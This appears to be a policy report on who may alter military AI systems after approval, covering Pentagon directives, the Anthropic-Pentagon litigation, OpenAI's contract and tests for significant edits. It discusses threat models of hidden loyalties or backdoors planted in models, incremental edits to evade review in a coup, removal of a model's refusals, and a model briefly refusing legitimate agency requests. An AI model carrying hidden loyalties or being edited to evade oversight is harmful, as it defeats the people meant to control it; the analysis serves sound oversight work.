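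The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable a system that troops depend on, or "materially modify" it without the federal government's knowledge and approval. This is a gain for a ministry worried about its suppliers. In the hypothetical fleet, the supplier's engineer could no longer lower the threshold on her own authority.

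But the rule restrains only companies and adversaries. The memorandum does not name the official who gives the government's approval, require approval from more than one official, or require that the people who approved the earlier version be told of the change. An official who wanted the threshold lowered could approve the change himself. The plotter in the hypothetical force needed three people for a corrupt update. The rule makes only the supplier's staff harder to use, and it does not do even that if a government official is in the plot.

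Two of the memorandum's definitions also affect whom a military AI obeys. The government must buy systems that are "steerable", which means that someone can shape their internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. Any force needs steerable systems to some degree, but so does a plotter. The revised directive must also ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as one that exercises authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Without that definition, the requirement could lead to the flaw that Forethought fears, in which machines give too much weight to one person's orders. A developer who took the definition seriously could train machines to refuse unlawful orders, but another could train them to assume that an order from the top is lawful and still claim to be following the text.

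Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. If that happened on an ally's territory, the ally might stop American forces from using its bases or airspace. He suspected that adversaries might therefore manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident.

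His argument for keeping the reviews rigorous is good, and his point about adversaries applies to updates as much as to new weapons. However, none of his six questions asks who may alter a weapon after approval. That may not be his fault, because he had very little information to work with. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

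A memo on counter-drone systems gives some idea of where policy is heading. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it on 28 September. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an approving office does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

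There is a case for all of this, since a base without working defences is in danger while it waits for approval. But many of these weapons defend bases against objects, so they probably skip the senior review already. That leaves the safety and legal reviews as the main checks on them, and an official who doubts an update must now justify the doubt in writing by a deadline. The memo, as reported, leaves open who decides whether a change is material.

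### What Congress hears

Congress learns about changes to policy more reliably than about changes to weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon did issue a new directive in September without announcing it, the committees should have been told by the end of October.

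Neither duty covers an edit that keeps a weapon within its existing approval. If a service decided that a lower threshold was not a substantial difference, it would have no new approval to report. Notice can also arrive up to 30 days after the fact, too late for anyone to object.

The defence bill for 2027 could put some of this into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to ensure that humans keep authority over the lethal use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which the Pentagon can replace by itself, but this provision concerns authority over the use of force rather than authority over the software.

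The Senate committee's text is not binding until both chambers agree on a final bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Anything the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished will therefore go to new chairs, who may well be more sympathetic to Gallego's worries.

### The targeting doctrine and the new command

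In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. The revised document is not classified, but the Pentagon did not publish it. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present a human starts each action. According to a new chapter on the future, there will be systems in which AI starts actions while humans monitor them, and the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems".

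A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's account and the chapter's can both be true, because the chapter is about the future. The chapter also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

Doctrine instructs people but does not alter software, so somebody would have to change a targeting system's rules before it could act first, perhaps with a single setting that makes human approval optional. If the system could then select and attack targets by itself, it would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, and the change would need a senior review unless an exemption applied. A smaller change might not need one. For example, the software might still ask for approval but treat 30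 seconds of silence as a yes. An official who wanted to avoid a review could argue that an operator was still in control. The office that owns the system would first make that argument internally, citing the new doctrine as evidence that the department wanted to move in this direction.

Ownership of such systems is changing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous systems for the whole US military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes his reason, that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans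 to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

Until then, an office for unmanned systems does the preparatory work. Hegseth created it by memo in the summer, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes it as a small organisation that recommends where money should go and is testing a faster way to buy weapons, while the armed services keep most of the funds and run most of the programmes. The power to change a drone's rules therefore probably stays, for now, with the service that bought it and the supplier.

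The command could combine these powers. Hegseth wants it to have budget and buying authority like that of Special Operations Command, which buys much of its own equipment. Directive 3000.09 requires the head of Special Operations Command, like the civilian secretaries of the armed services, to test changed weapons, arrange their legal reviews and submit them for senior review. If the new commander had the same duties, he would own the drones, decide whether a change needed outside approval, and be responsible for testing it. A Senate committee's version of the command, in section 917 of its 2027 defence bill, would also give it operational test authority, but less authority to buy equipment than Hegseth wants.

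A single owner can keep a consistent record of versions, whereas a dozen separate programmes might each lose track of their own. Engineers who work next to the crews can also fix faults sooner. But with a single source of updates, a plotter would need to recruit fewer people. The better records would be worth having only if somebody outside the command could read them.

Congress may not get to set the terms for AUTOWARCOM. National Law Review says the president can establish such a command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but Vincent reports that it needs statutory authorisation. Trump's re-establishment of Space Command in 2019 supports National Law Review's view, although the special buying powers may still need legislation and the commander would need Senate confirmation. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM,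 As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* cast doubt on whether the 2027 bill would back the plan. The two officials in charge, who report directly to Hegseth, wrote that if legislation does not pass, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary."

### Weapons reviews in law, Britain and Geneva

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention modifications, but the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews also covers weapons that are modified after passing one.

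The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under national policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for a legal review of any intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. As written, this requirement is broader than the senior review, because it covers semi-autonomous weapons and the modification need not be substantial. But lawyers can review only the changes they are sent, and few people would think to send them a new threshold.

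Weapons lawyers mostly ask whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether it causes needless suffering. A drone that obeyed one general above the constitution could meet both tests. The laws of war also may not cover a coup that nobody resists, because it may not count as an armed conflict. Under the American directive, however, legal reviews must address domestic law as well as international law. A reviewer who saw a rule that put the president's orders above a court's could therefore object that the weapon was built to break American law, although she has no instructions to look for such a rule.

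Britain has ratified the protocol, so it is legally required to carry out these reviews. Its Ministry of Defence also published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive covers AI across British defence, including planning and analysis tools as well as weapons, throughout a system's life. It also makes named senior officers answerable for the responsible use of AI in their parts of the organisation. A British official worried about an edit to a target-ranking tool could therefore invoke this policy, while an American counterpart might first have to show that the tool was part of a weapon. But the senior officers belong to the same ministry as the people who want the edit, so they are better placed to prevent careless changes than to block one that a minister wants.

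In Geneva, states have negotiated for years over a draft text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Broadly, the draft would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and require human judgement and control over the rest. The negotiators work by consensus, which in practice gives any large military power a veto. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported on 4 September that US and Russian opposition had cast doubt on any agreement. Such a treaty would mainly protect people whom a weapon might wrongly attack in war, and would do much less for a parliament whose own army's software had changed.

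### Approvers who answer to one executive

The existing rules would stop some plotters. An edit that sent border drones to the capital would change their mission, surroundings and targets, so Directive 3000.09 would clearly require a new review. A colonel or a contractor acting alone would have to hide the edit from testers and lawyers as well as from the three senior officials.

A president or defence secretary would have a much easier time. The three under secretaries, the deputy secretary who grants waivers, the testing director and the department's general counsel are all political appointees within one department. The vice chairman is a serving officer whom the president appoints. Some of them would surely refuse to take part in a coup, and the Senate has to confirm their permanent successors. But six signatures are a weaker safeguard when the people signing have the same boss. A president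 could also have the directive itself rewritten, and would not have to tell Congress until afterwards.

Understaffing may be a more immediate problem. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI division to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Any approval process that depends on expert advice about changes would need enough experts to provide it.

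Decision-support software may fall outside Directive 3000.09 entirely. According to press reports, Lavender ranked people and left the attack to others. An American equivalent might not count as a weapon system, in which case the directive's senior review and retesting requirements would not apply. If it did count, it would probably be semi-autonomous, because an operator still picks each target from the list. It would then need testing and a legal review but no senior review, no matter how much someone altered the scores. CSIS would close this gap by treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, with its own regulation and training.

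That would bring in a great many programs, including some that only sort photographs, and the senior officials could not review every update to all of them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions, arguing that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Under either approach, a software edit could still easily move a program into or out of the definition. An administrator can make a program that suggests targets select them instead by removing the step that asks for approval, and the directive would then apply to it only if someone reported the edit.

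## What the company that supplies the model can change

President Trump's June memorandum bars suppliers from materially changing a system that troops depend on unless the government approves. Whether a supplier could make such a change without help depends mostly on where the model runs.

### On whose computers

If a model runs in the supplier's cloud, the customer sends requests over a network and receives answers. The supplier's engineers can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or adjust its filters within hours, and the customer may not notice. They can also monitor use of the service and suspend it.

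An isolated government network has no connection to the internet, so the company cannot access a model that runs there. The company can train a new version and hand it over, but someone on the government's side has to install it. That person can test the new version first, or refuse it and keep the old one.

A ministry that holds a model's weights and has the right to alter them may be able to change the model without the supplier. EdgeRunner AI removed most refusals from its military version of an OpenAI model without OpenAI's help. A ministry with good enough engineers could do the same to any model whose files it can open.

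The table gives the usual division of powers, though a contract can change much of it.

| Action | Supplier's cloud | Isolated government network | Ministry holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change trained behaviour | Supplier | Supplier trains a new version, government installs it | Ministry |
| Change filters and standing instructions | Supplier, sometimes the customer | Government or its contractor | Ministry |
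| Suspend the model | Supplier or customer | Government | Ministry |
| See what users ask | Supplier, if the contract allows it | Government | Ministry |

AI models often reach the armed forces through companies other than the developer. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that Anthropic's language model, Claude, reached classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a military platform made by the software firm Palantir. In such an arrangement, the agreement between the two companies may matter more than the developer's agreement with the Pentagon. Palantir may also be able to edit Claude's standing instructions when Anthropic cannot.

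In the hypothetical fleet of 200 drones, the supplier's engineer could lower the confidence threshold from her desk if the drones fetched their settings from her company's servers. If the drones were on an isolated network, she would need an administrator at the ministry to load the new file. If the ministry held everything itself, she could not change the threshold, but the ministry's own engineer could lower it without anyone outside the ministry knowing.

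### The dispute over Claude

The fullest public account of a supplier's control over a military AI is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

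In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth's January 2026 memo extended to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI makes possible. He was negotiating with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also one of the senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09.

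Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

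Anthropic refused, and on the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same afternoon and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal paperwork followed in early March.

Up to this point, the dispute was about how Claude could be used. A usage policy is a promise by the customer and does not change the model, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. But the government argued that Anthropic could change Claude itself, to justify calling the company a risk.

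### What each side told the courts

In a memo dated 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company's role ended once it had delivered the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed Claude or see what the department asks it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the company cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic can change the model only by training a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before it enters operational use.

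The government eventually retreated from the claim about access after delivery and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" of delivery. Judge Lin thought this argument hurt the government's case, because it meant Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the department's terms. She also found nothing in the government's record to explain why its own tests would miss hidden biases.

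On technical grounds, the second argument is much better than the first. It resembles Forethought's worry about secret loyalties that begin inside an AI company. But it applies to every company that trains a model out of the customer's sight, so it is a good reason to test all of their models rather than single out Anthropic. Judge Lin found that the government had not shown why tests would fail to catch such a change, but did not find that they would catch it.

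Michael's memo also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond the usage policy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the company's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

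If Michael's account is right, a commander might have had to call a company during a battle, and the Pentagon understandably objected. However, approving uses of a model is a different power from approving changes to it. A ministry could refuse to let a supplier judge its operations and still ask for the supplier's signature before anyone retrains the model.

Anthropic decided what went into each version of Claude, and the department decided whether to accept it. Neither could put new trained behaviour into service through the normal process without the other's agreement, although other people could probably still edit the instructions and documents used with the model.

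### Two rulings

Judge Lin set aside Hegseth's designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it.

But Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this act covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. In dissent, Judge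 Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do.

Judge Lin described the usage policy as purely contractual, while Judge Katsas relied on restrictions inside the model. Both can be right, because the parties can quickly amend a contract without changing the model. A trained refusal lasts until somebody alters or replaces the model. If Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause on 27 February, Claude might still have refused some lawful requests the next morning. Something similar happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

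The appeals ruling could affect suppliers that have never refused the Pentagon anything. National Law Review warns that a developer who can send out software updates might now count as a potential supply chain risk, because an update could "manipulate" the product. The ruling could also make companies wary of building the law-following machines that O'Keefe and his colleagues want. In principle, a model that refuses only illegal orders is compatible with "any lawful use". But if the model refuses an order that the government says is lawful, the supplier has trained in a restriction, and on the majority's reading the supplier's good intentions are no defence.

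On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the panel turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

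The ban remains in force for now. By 11 September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", in remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He now gave a simpler reason for calling Anthropic a risk, which was that its terms ruled out uses such as weapons development. In the reported remarks, he does not mention anyone disabling Claude remotely.

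### What OpenAI has published and what it has only described

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth announced the designation. Nobody has published the full contract. OpenAI has quoted parts of it and described others. Both accounts come from the company, but the quotations are better evidence of the contract's terms.

The quoted wording allows "any lawful use" and ties the controversial cases to existing law and Pentagon policy, including the policy on autonomous weapons. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the word "intentionally" could undo the ban, because surveillance can be a by-product of some other task. She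 also points out that the government interprets those laws first, and is often the only one interpreting them when a decision is made.

The only description of OpenAI's control over the model is its own. The company says that the Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud and that OpenAI keeps control of a "safety stack", the filters and monitoring around the model. It says that it can run and update classifiers, which are programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and that its staff with security clearances stay involved. It also says that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". In July it added that its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

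The July statement is stricter than the quoted wording. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so directing one could be a lawful use. The unpublished part of the contract may contain an outright ban, or OpenAI may mean something narrow by "direct". If the words "as they exist today" work as OpenAI says, Trump's rewrite of the directive would not loosen the company's contract, and the executive could not relax this rule by rewriting its own policy, as it usually can. Outsiders cannot check this without the full contract.

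By its own account, OpenAI has much the same power that Michael accused Anthropic of having. An engineer who tightened a classifier could make the model refuse a whole category of military requests overnight. It seems more likely that the Pentagon accepted the arrangement because it trusted OpenAI not to use this power than because, as Tillipman thinks, the arrangement eliminates the risk that the supplier will disable the system during an operation. OpenAI controls access to its cloud service, so that risk seems to remain. Judge Lin reached a related conclusion about Anthropic, that "trust" was the only factor unique to the company that the government still relied on.

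It is unclear what happens when the safety stack blocks something that the contract permits. Tillipman reads the January memo as a sign that the department would expect the block to be removed. Altman told his staff that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". By his account, then, the safeguard depends partly on OpenAI staying ahead of its competitors. Under the June memorandum, an updated classifier might also count as a material modification, in which case OpenAI would need the government's approval to update its own safety layer.

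A cloud service is also poorly suited to a drone that has to fly through jamming, so a cloud-only rule probably keeps OpenAI's models out of some weapons. But the rule would not stop a model in a data centre from choosing the drone's targets before take-off.

### Policy made by contract

Tillipman objects more broadly that the United States now governs military AI through private agreements. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can amend it whenever they like, whereas a statute is debated publicly and binds everyone. OpenAI amended its contract's surveillance terms without any formal legal or governance review, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google.

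Contracts are also hard to enforce against a government. Under ordinary federal procurement rules, the government can order changes to a contract or end it for its own convenience. A company that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and claim money later. Many of the AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", a looser kind of agreement that includes only the dispute procedures the parties negotiated.

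A right to withdraw the model does not prevent misuse, because the company would act only after the misuse had happened. The company may also be unable to withdraw the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

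The government can also use contracts to remove rules from a model. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing to produce an analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A company that accepted the clause might have to retrain its model to comply.

Tillipman thinks technical controls may achieve what contract terms cannot, because they work at the moment of use. The same is probably true of controlling edits to the model. A ministry that holds the weights could easily ignore a clause requiring the supplier's consent, and the supplier would hardly need one if the model ran on its own servers. Such a clause would be most useful on an isolated network, where the ministry relies on the supplier for new versions and the supplier could withhold the next one if the ministry broke the agreement.

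### The supplier's consent as a second signature

The officials who sign under Directive 3000.09 all work for the president, directly or indirectly. Amodei does not, so he could turn down the defence secretary and keep his job. An under secretary who did the same might have been dismissed that day. A supplier's refusal also tends to become public, as Anthropic's did, which gives legislators and judges a chance to react.

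A supplier knows things about an edit that the ministry may not, because it has the training data and earlier versions of the model and has seen how similar changes went wrong. Amodei told Michael that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. But a company that cannot see how the customer uses its model knows little about what an edit will do in the field.

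Events in 2026 weakened Forethought's argument that governments can't rewrite their suppliers' terms alone. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic sign, but it found another supplier within hours. However, it gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran in the meantime. A supplier's refusal can therefore delay the government by months if its forces already depend on the model, though possibly not much longer.

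A plotter inside the ministry who needs the supplier to retrain a model has to persuade people he cannot fire. If the ministry held the model's weights and employed its own engineers, the three people needed for a corrupt update to the hypothetical force of 10,000 drones might all answer to the minister who wanted the change.

The main objection is that nobody elected the supplier. Hegseth wrote that the fate of the armed forces belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) raises a more practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Amodei himself accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military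 decisions.

A veto limited to edits would partly answer this objection. The rules the government had already approved would stay in force, and the supplier could not give or stop orders. But some edits are urgent. If enemy tanks appeared with new camouflage and the supplier took two weeks to agree to a retrained recognition model, soldiers could die because of the delay.

Suppliers are also vulnerable to commercial pressure. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Altman warned his staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." Anthropic held out despite the cost, but it would be unwise to rely on other companies to do the same.

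War further weakens the supplier's position. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during a conflict. A leader would probably have the best chance of pushing through a dangerous edit during a war.

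The most important objection for coups is that the supplier itself may plant the loyalty, in which case its signature on its own update would be worthless as a check. The supplier's consent is therefore useful mainly for edits the ministry proposes, and someone else has to check the edits the supplier writes.

### A review body inside the company

A supplier can make its signature more trustworthy by having people inside the company watch its leaders. Google DeepMind tried to do without formal oversight of this kind. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi relays Andreas Kirsch's view that the company relied on a strong safety culture and good leadership, and that this failed when tested. Google signed a Pentagon contract that, in Kirsch's view, left the department with all the leverage, even though 600 employees had signed a letter against giving in.

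*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, published by someone who had left Google DeepMind, proposes two standards. A human must exercise appropriate control over each decision to use force, and the company's AI must not search bulk data to profile people who are not already specific subjects of investigation. A seven-member body of senior staff would check contracts against these standards. Four members would come from AI research, two would come from the government sales division, and one would bring independent expertise. Contracts that might breach a standard would be reviewed before signing, normally within ten business days.

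The body could not block a contract or suspend a model. It would give its findings to the company's leaders, who could overrule it. But all the company's AI staff would receive an annual report of how often the leaders had done so, and the leaders would have to give 30 days' notice before changing the body's mandate or structure. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memoranda that showed why the intended uses were lawful.

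The company would hold the power to suspend, so any application that came close to either standard would have to run in the cloud, where the company could monitor it and cut it off. Isolated networks would get models only for other work, and only after the company had removed the models' general targeting and profiling abilities so thoroughly that restoring those abilities would cost more than it was worth. This requirement is much stricter than training a model to refuse, and EdgeRunner AI largely undid such training at little cost.

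The proposal would make it harder for a company to surrender quietly in the way Kirsch describes, because employees would learn that their leaders had overruled the body. But it has gaps as a check on changes. A contract triggers each review, so the body would examine a sale before it went through but might not see an update sent to the same customer a year later. Executives, including any who had planted a loyalty in a model, would still decide whether to suspend it.

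Outsiders would also learn little about the body's work, because the framework places its deliberations under attorney-client privilege, which lets the company choose what to disclose. A legislator who wanted to know whether the body had objected to a military contract would probably have to rely on the company's goodwill or a leak.

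## Deciding which changes need approval

Requiring signatures on every update could catch the ones that a review of contracts misses, but it would take more time than most signatories have. Suppose the 200 border drones receive 300 updates a year, each update needs eight signatures, and a signatory needs two hours to study one properly. Each of the eight would need 600 hours a year for this one fleet, or about 15 working weeks. Few officials senior enough to sign have that much time, so either the updates would wait while the drones flew with known faults, or the signatories would approve most of them without reading them.

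If the ministry requires signatures only for large changes, someone trying to seize power will make small ones. Changing a single sentence about whose orders come first could be enough. The ministry therefore needs a test of which edits are significant, and it should assume that some of the people who apply the test want to evade it.

### Four tests for a significant change

The simplest test is the type of file that someone edits, but this is a poor guide to how important the change is. New weights might need full approval, for example, while a settings file would not, and a clerk could apply this rule without understanding the edit. But lowering the drones' confidence threshold from 90 to 75 alters only one number in a settings file, while retraining on pictures of muddy tanks can alter millions of weights and barely affect what the drones attack.

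The Pentagon's September rule on AI-written code depends instead on whether the function being changed is critical to safety or security. Function is a better guide than file type, since the weights and the threshold both help choose targets, but someone still has to decide which functions are critical.

A second test is the stated purpose of the change, such as fixing a bug or adding a capability. US medical device regulation partly relies on this test. The Food and Drug Administration requires a new submission for a change that "could significantly affect" a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that under the agency's draft guidance on software, a security update would typically count as minor if it affected nothing else in the device.

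That condition is essential because the person who wants the change also describes its purpose, and a plotter would call his edit a security patch. Even an honest description can be wrong. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory (2016) gives the example of an operating system upgrade that unintentionally affects a device's code.

Testers can run the old and new versions through the same situations and count the differences in behaviour, rather than rely on descriptions of the change. This can also reveal effects that the edit's author did not expect, as when fine-tuning on a narrow subject alters behaviour elsewhere. But the result depends on which situations the testers choose. For example, a test using recorded flights over border country would not reveal a new rule about whose orders come first.

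The fourth test compares the new version with the last one that the signatories fully approved. Suppose the ministry treats a change of more than three points in the threshold as significant, and an engineer lowers the threshold from 90 by one point a month. If testers compare each version with the previous month's, they will never see a significant change, and after 15 months the threshold will be 75. If they compare each version with the one approved in April, the fourth edit, to 86, will need approval.

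Directive 3000.09's "substantially differ" test already uses the approved version as its baseline. The FDA likewise tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version the agency last cleared, and to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. On a military drone, an engineer could lower the threshold by three points, extend the permitted zone by two kilometres and shorten the time the drone must track a vehicle before firing. Each change might pass alone, but together they could lead the drone to attack a farm trailer it would previously have ignored.

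This test can fail as well, because the baseline moves each time the signatories approve a new version. If they approve one every year and compare it only with the previous year's, a plotter can still make a large change gradually. Keeping the original version as a second baseline would help. The test also doesn't specify how to measure a difference. It is probably best to compare behaviour with the last fully approved version, and to keep a short list of subjects on which any edit needs approval.

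### What changed in Gaza after October 2023

During Israel's war in Gaza, people reportedly changed the settings and limits around a targeting system called Lavender while the software kept its name. The fullest account is an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, republished as Transcend Media Service's *Lavender* (2024), which draws on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found it was right about their links to Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then authorised its sweeping use.

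One of the six, a senior officer identified as B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He added that at times a broader definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence staff. The number of people marked changed with the threshold and peaked at 37,000.

If B. is right, the accuracy check no longer applied to the system once someone lowered the threshold. To take an invented example, suppose that 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 90 per cent of them are operatives. A lower threshold adds 10,000 people, of whom 60 per cent are operatives. Overall accuracy falls to 80 per cent, and the number of people wrongly marked rises from 2,000 to 6,000. It is not known whether anyone repeated the check after the threshold changed.

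The limits on civilian deaths changed too. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that immediately let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk up to five, and only rarely ten or more. An order on 8 October allowed all strikes together to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, but the military leadership removed this cap two days later.

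On 5 November the leadership began requiring special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. It had tightened the rules again by late January, although mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered ten or fewer. But B. remembers that the limit for a junior militant was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, and later rose again.

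The IDF (2024), Israel's military, rejects much of the reporting on Lavender. Its account, updated in October 2026, calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" for organising intelligence and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. According to the IDF, an analyst must identify each target, an authorised officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides on each strike. The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently followed the law.

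The change to the civilian limits is well established. The Times verified the orders with officers who knew their content, and the army mainly disputes whether its conduct was lawful. The evidence for the lower threshold is weaker because it rests largely on B.'s account.

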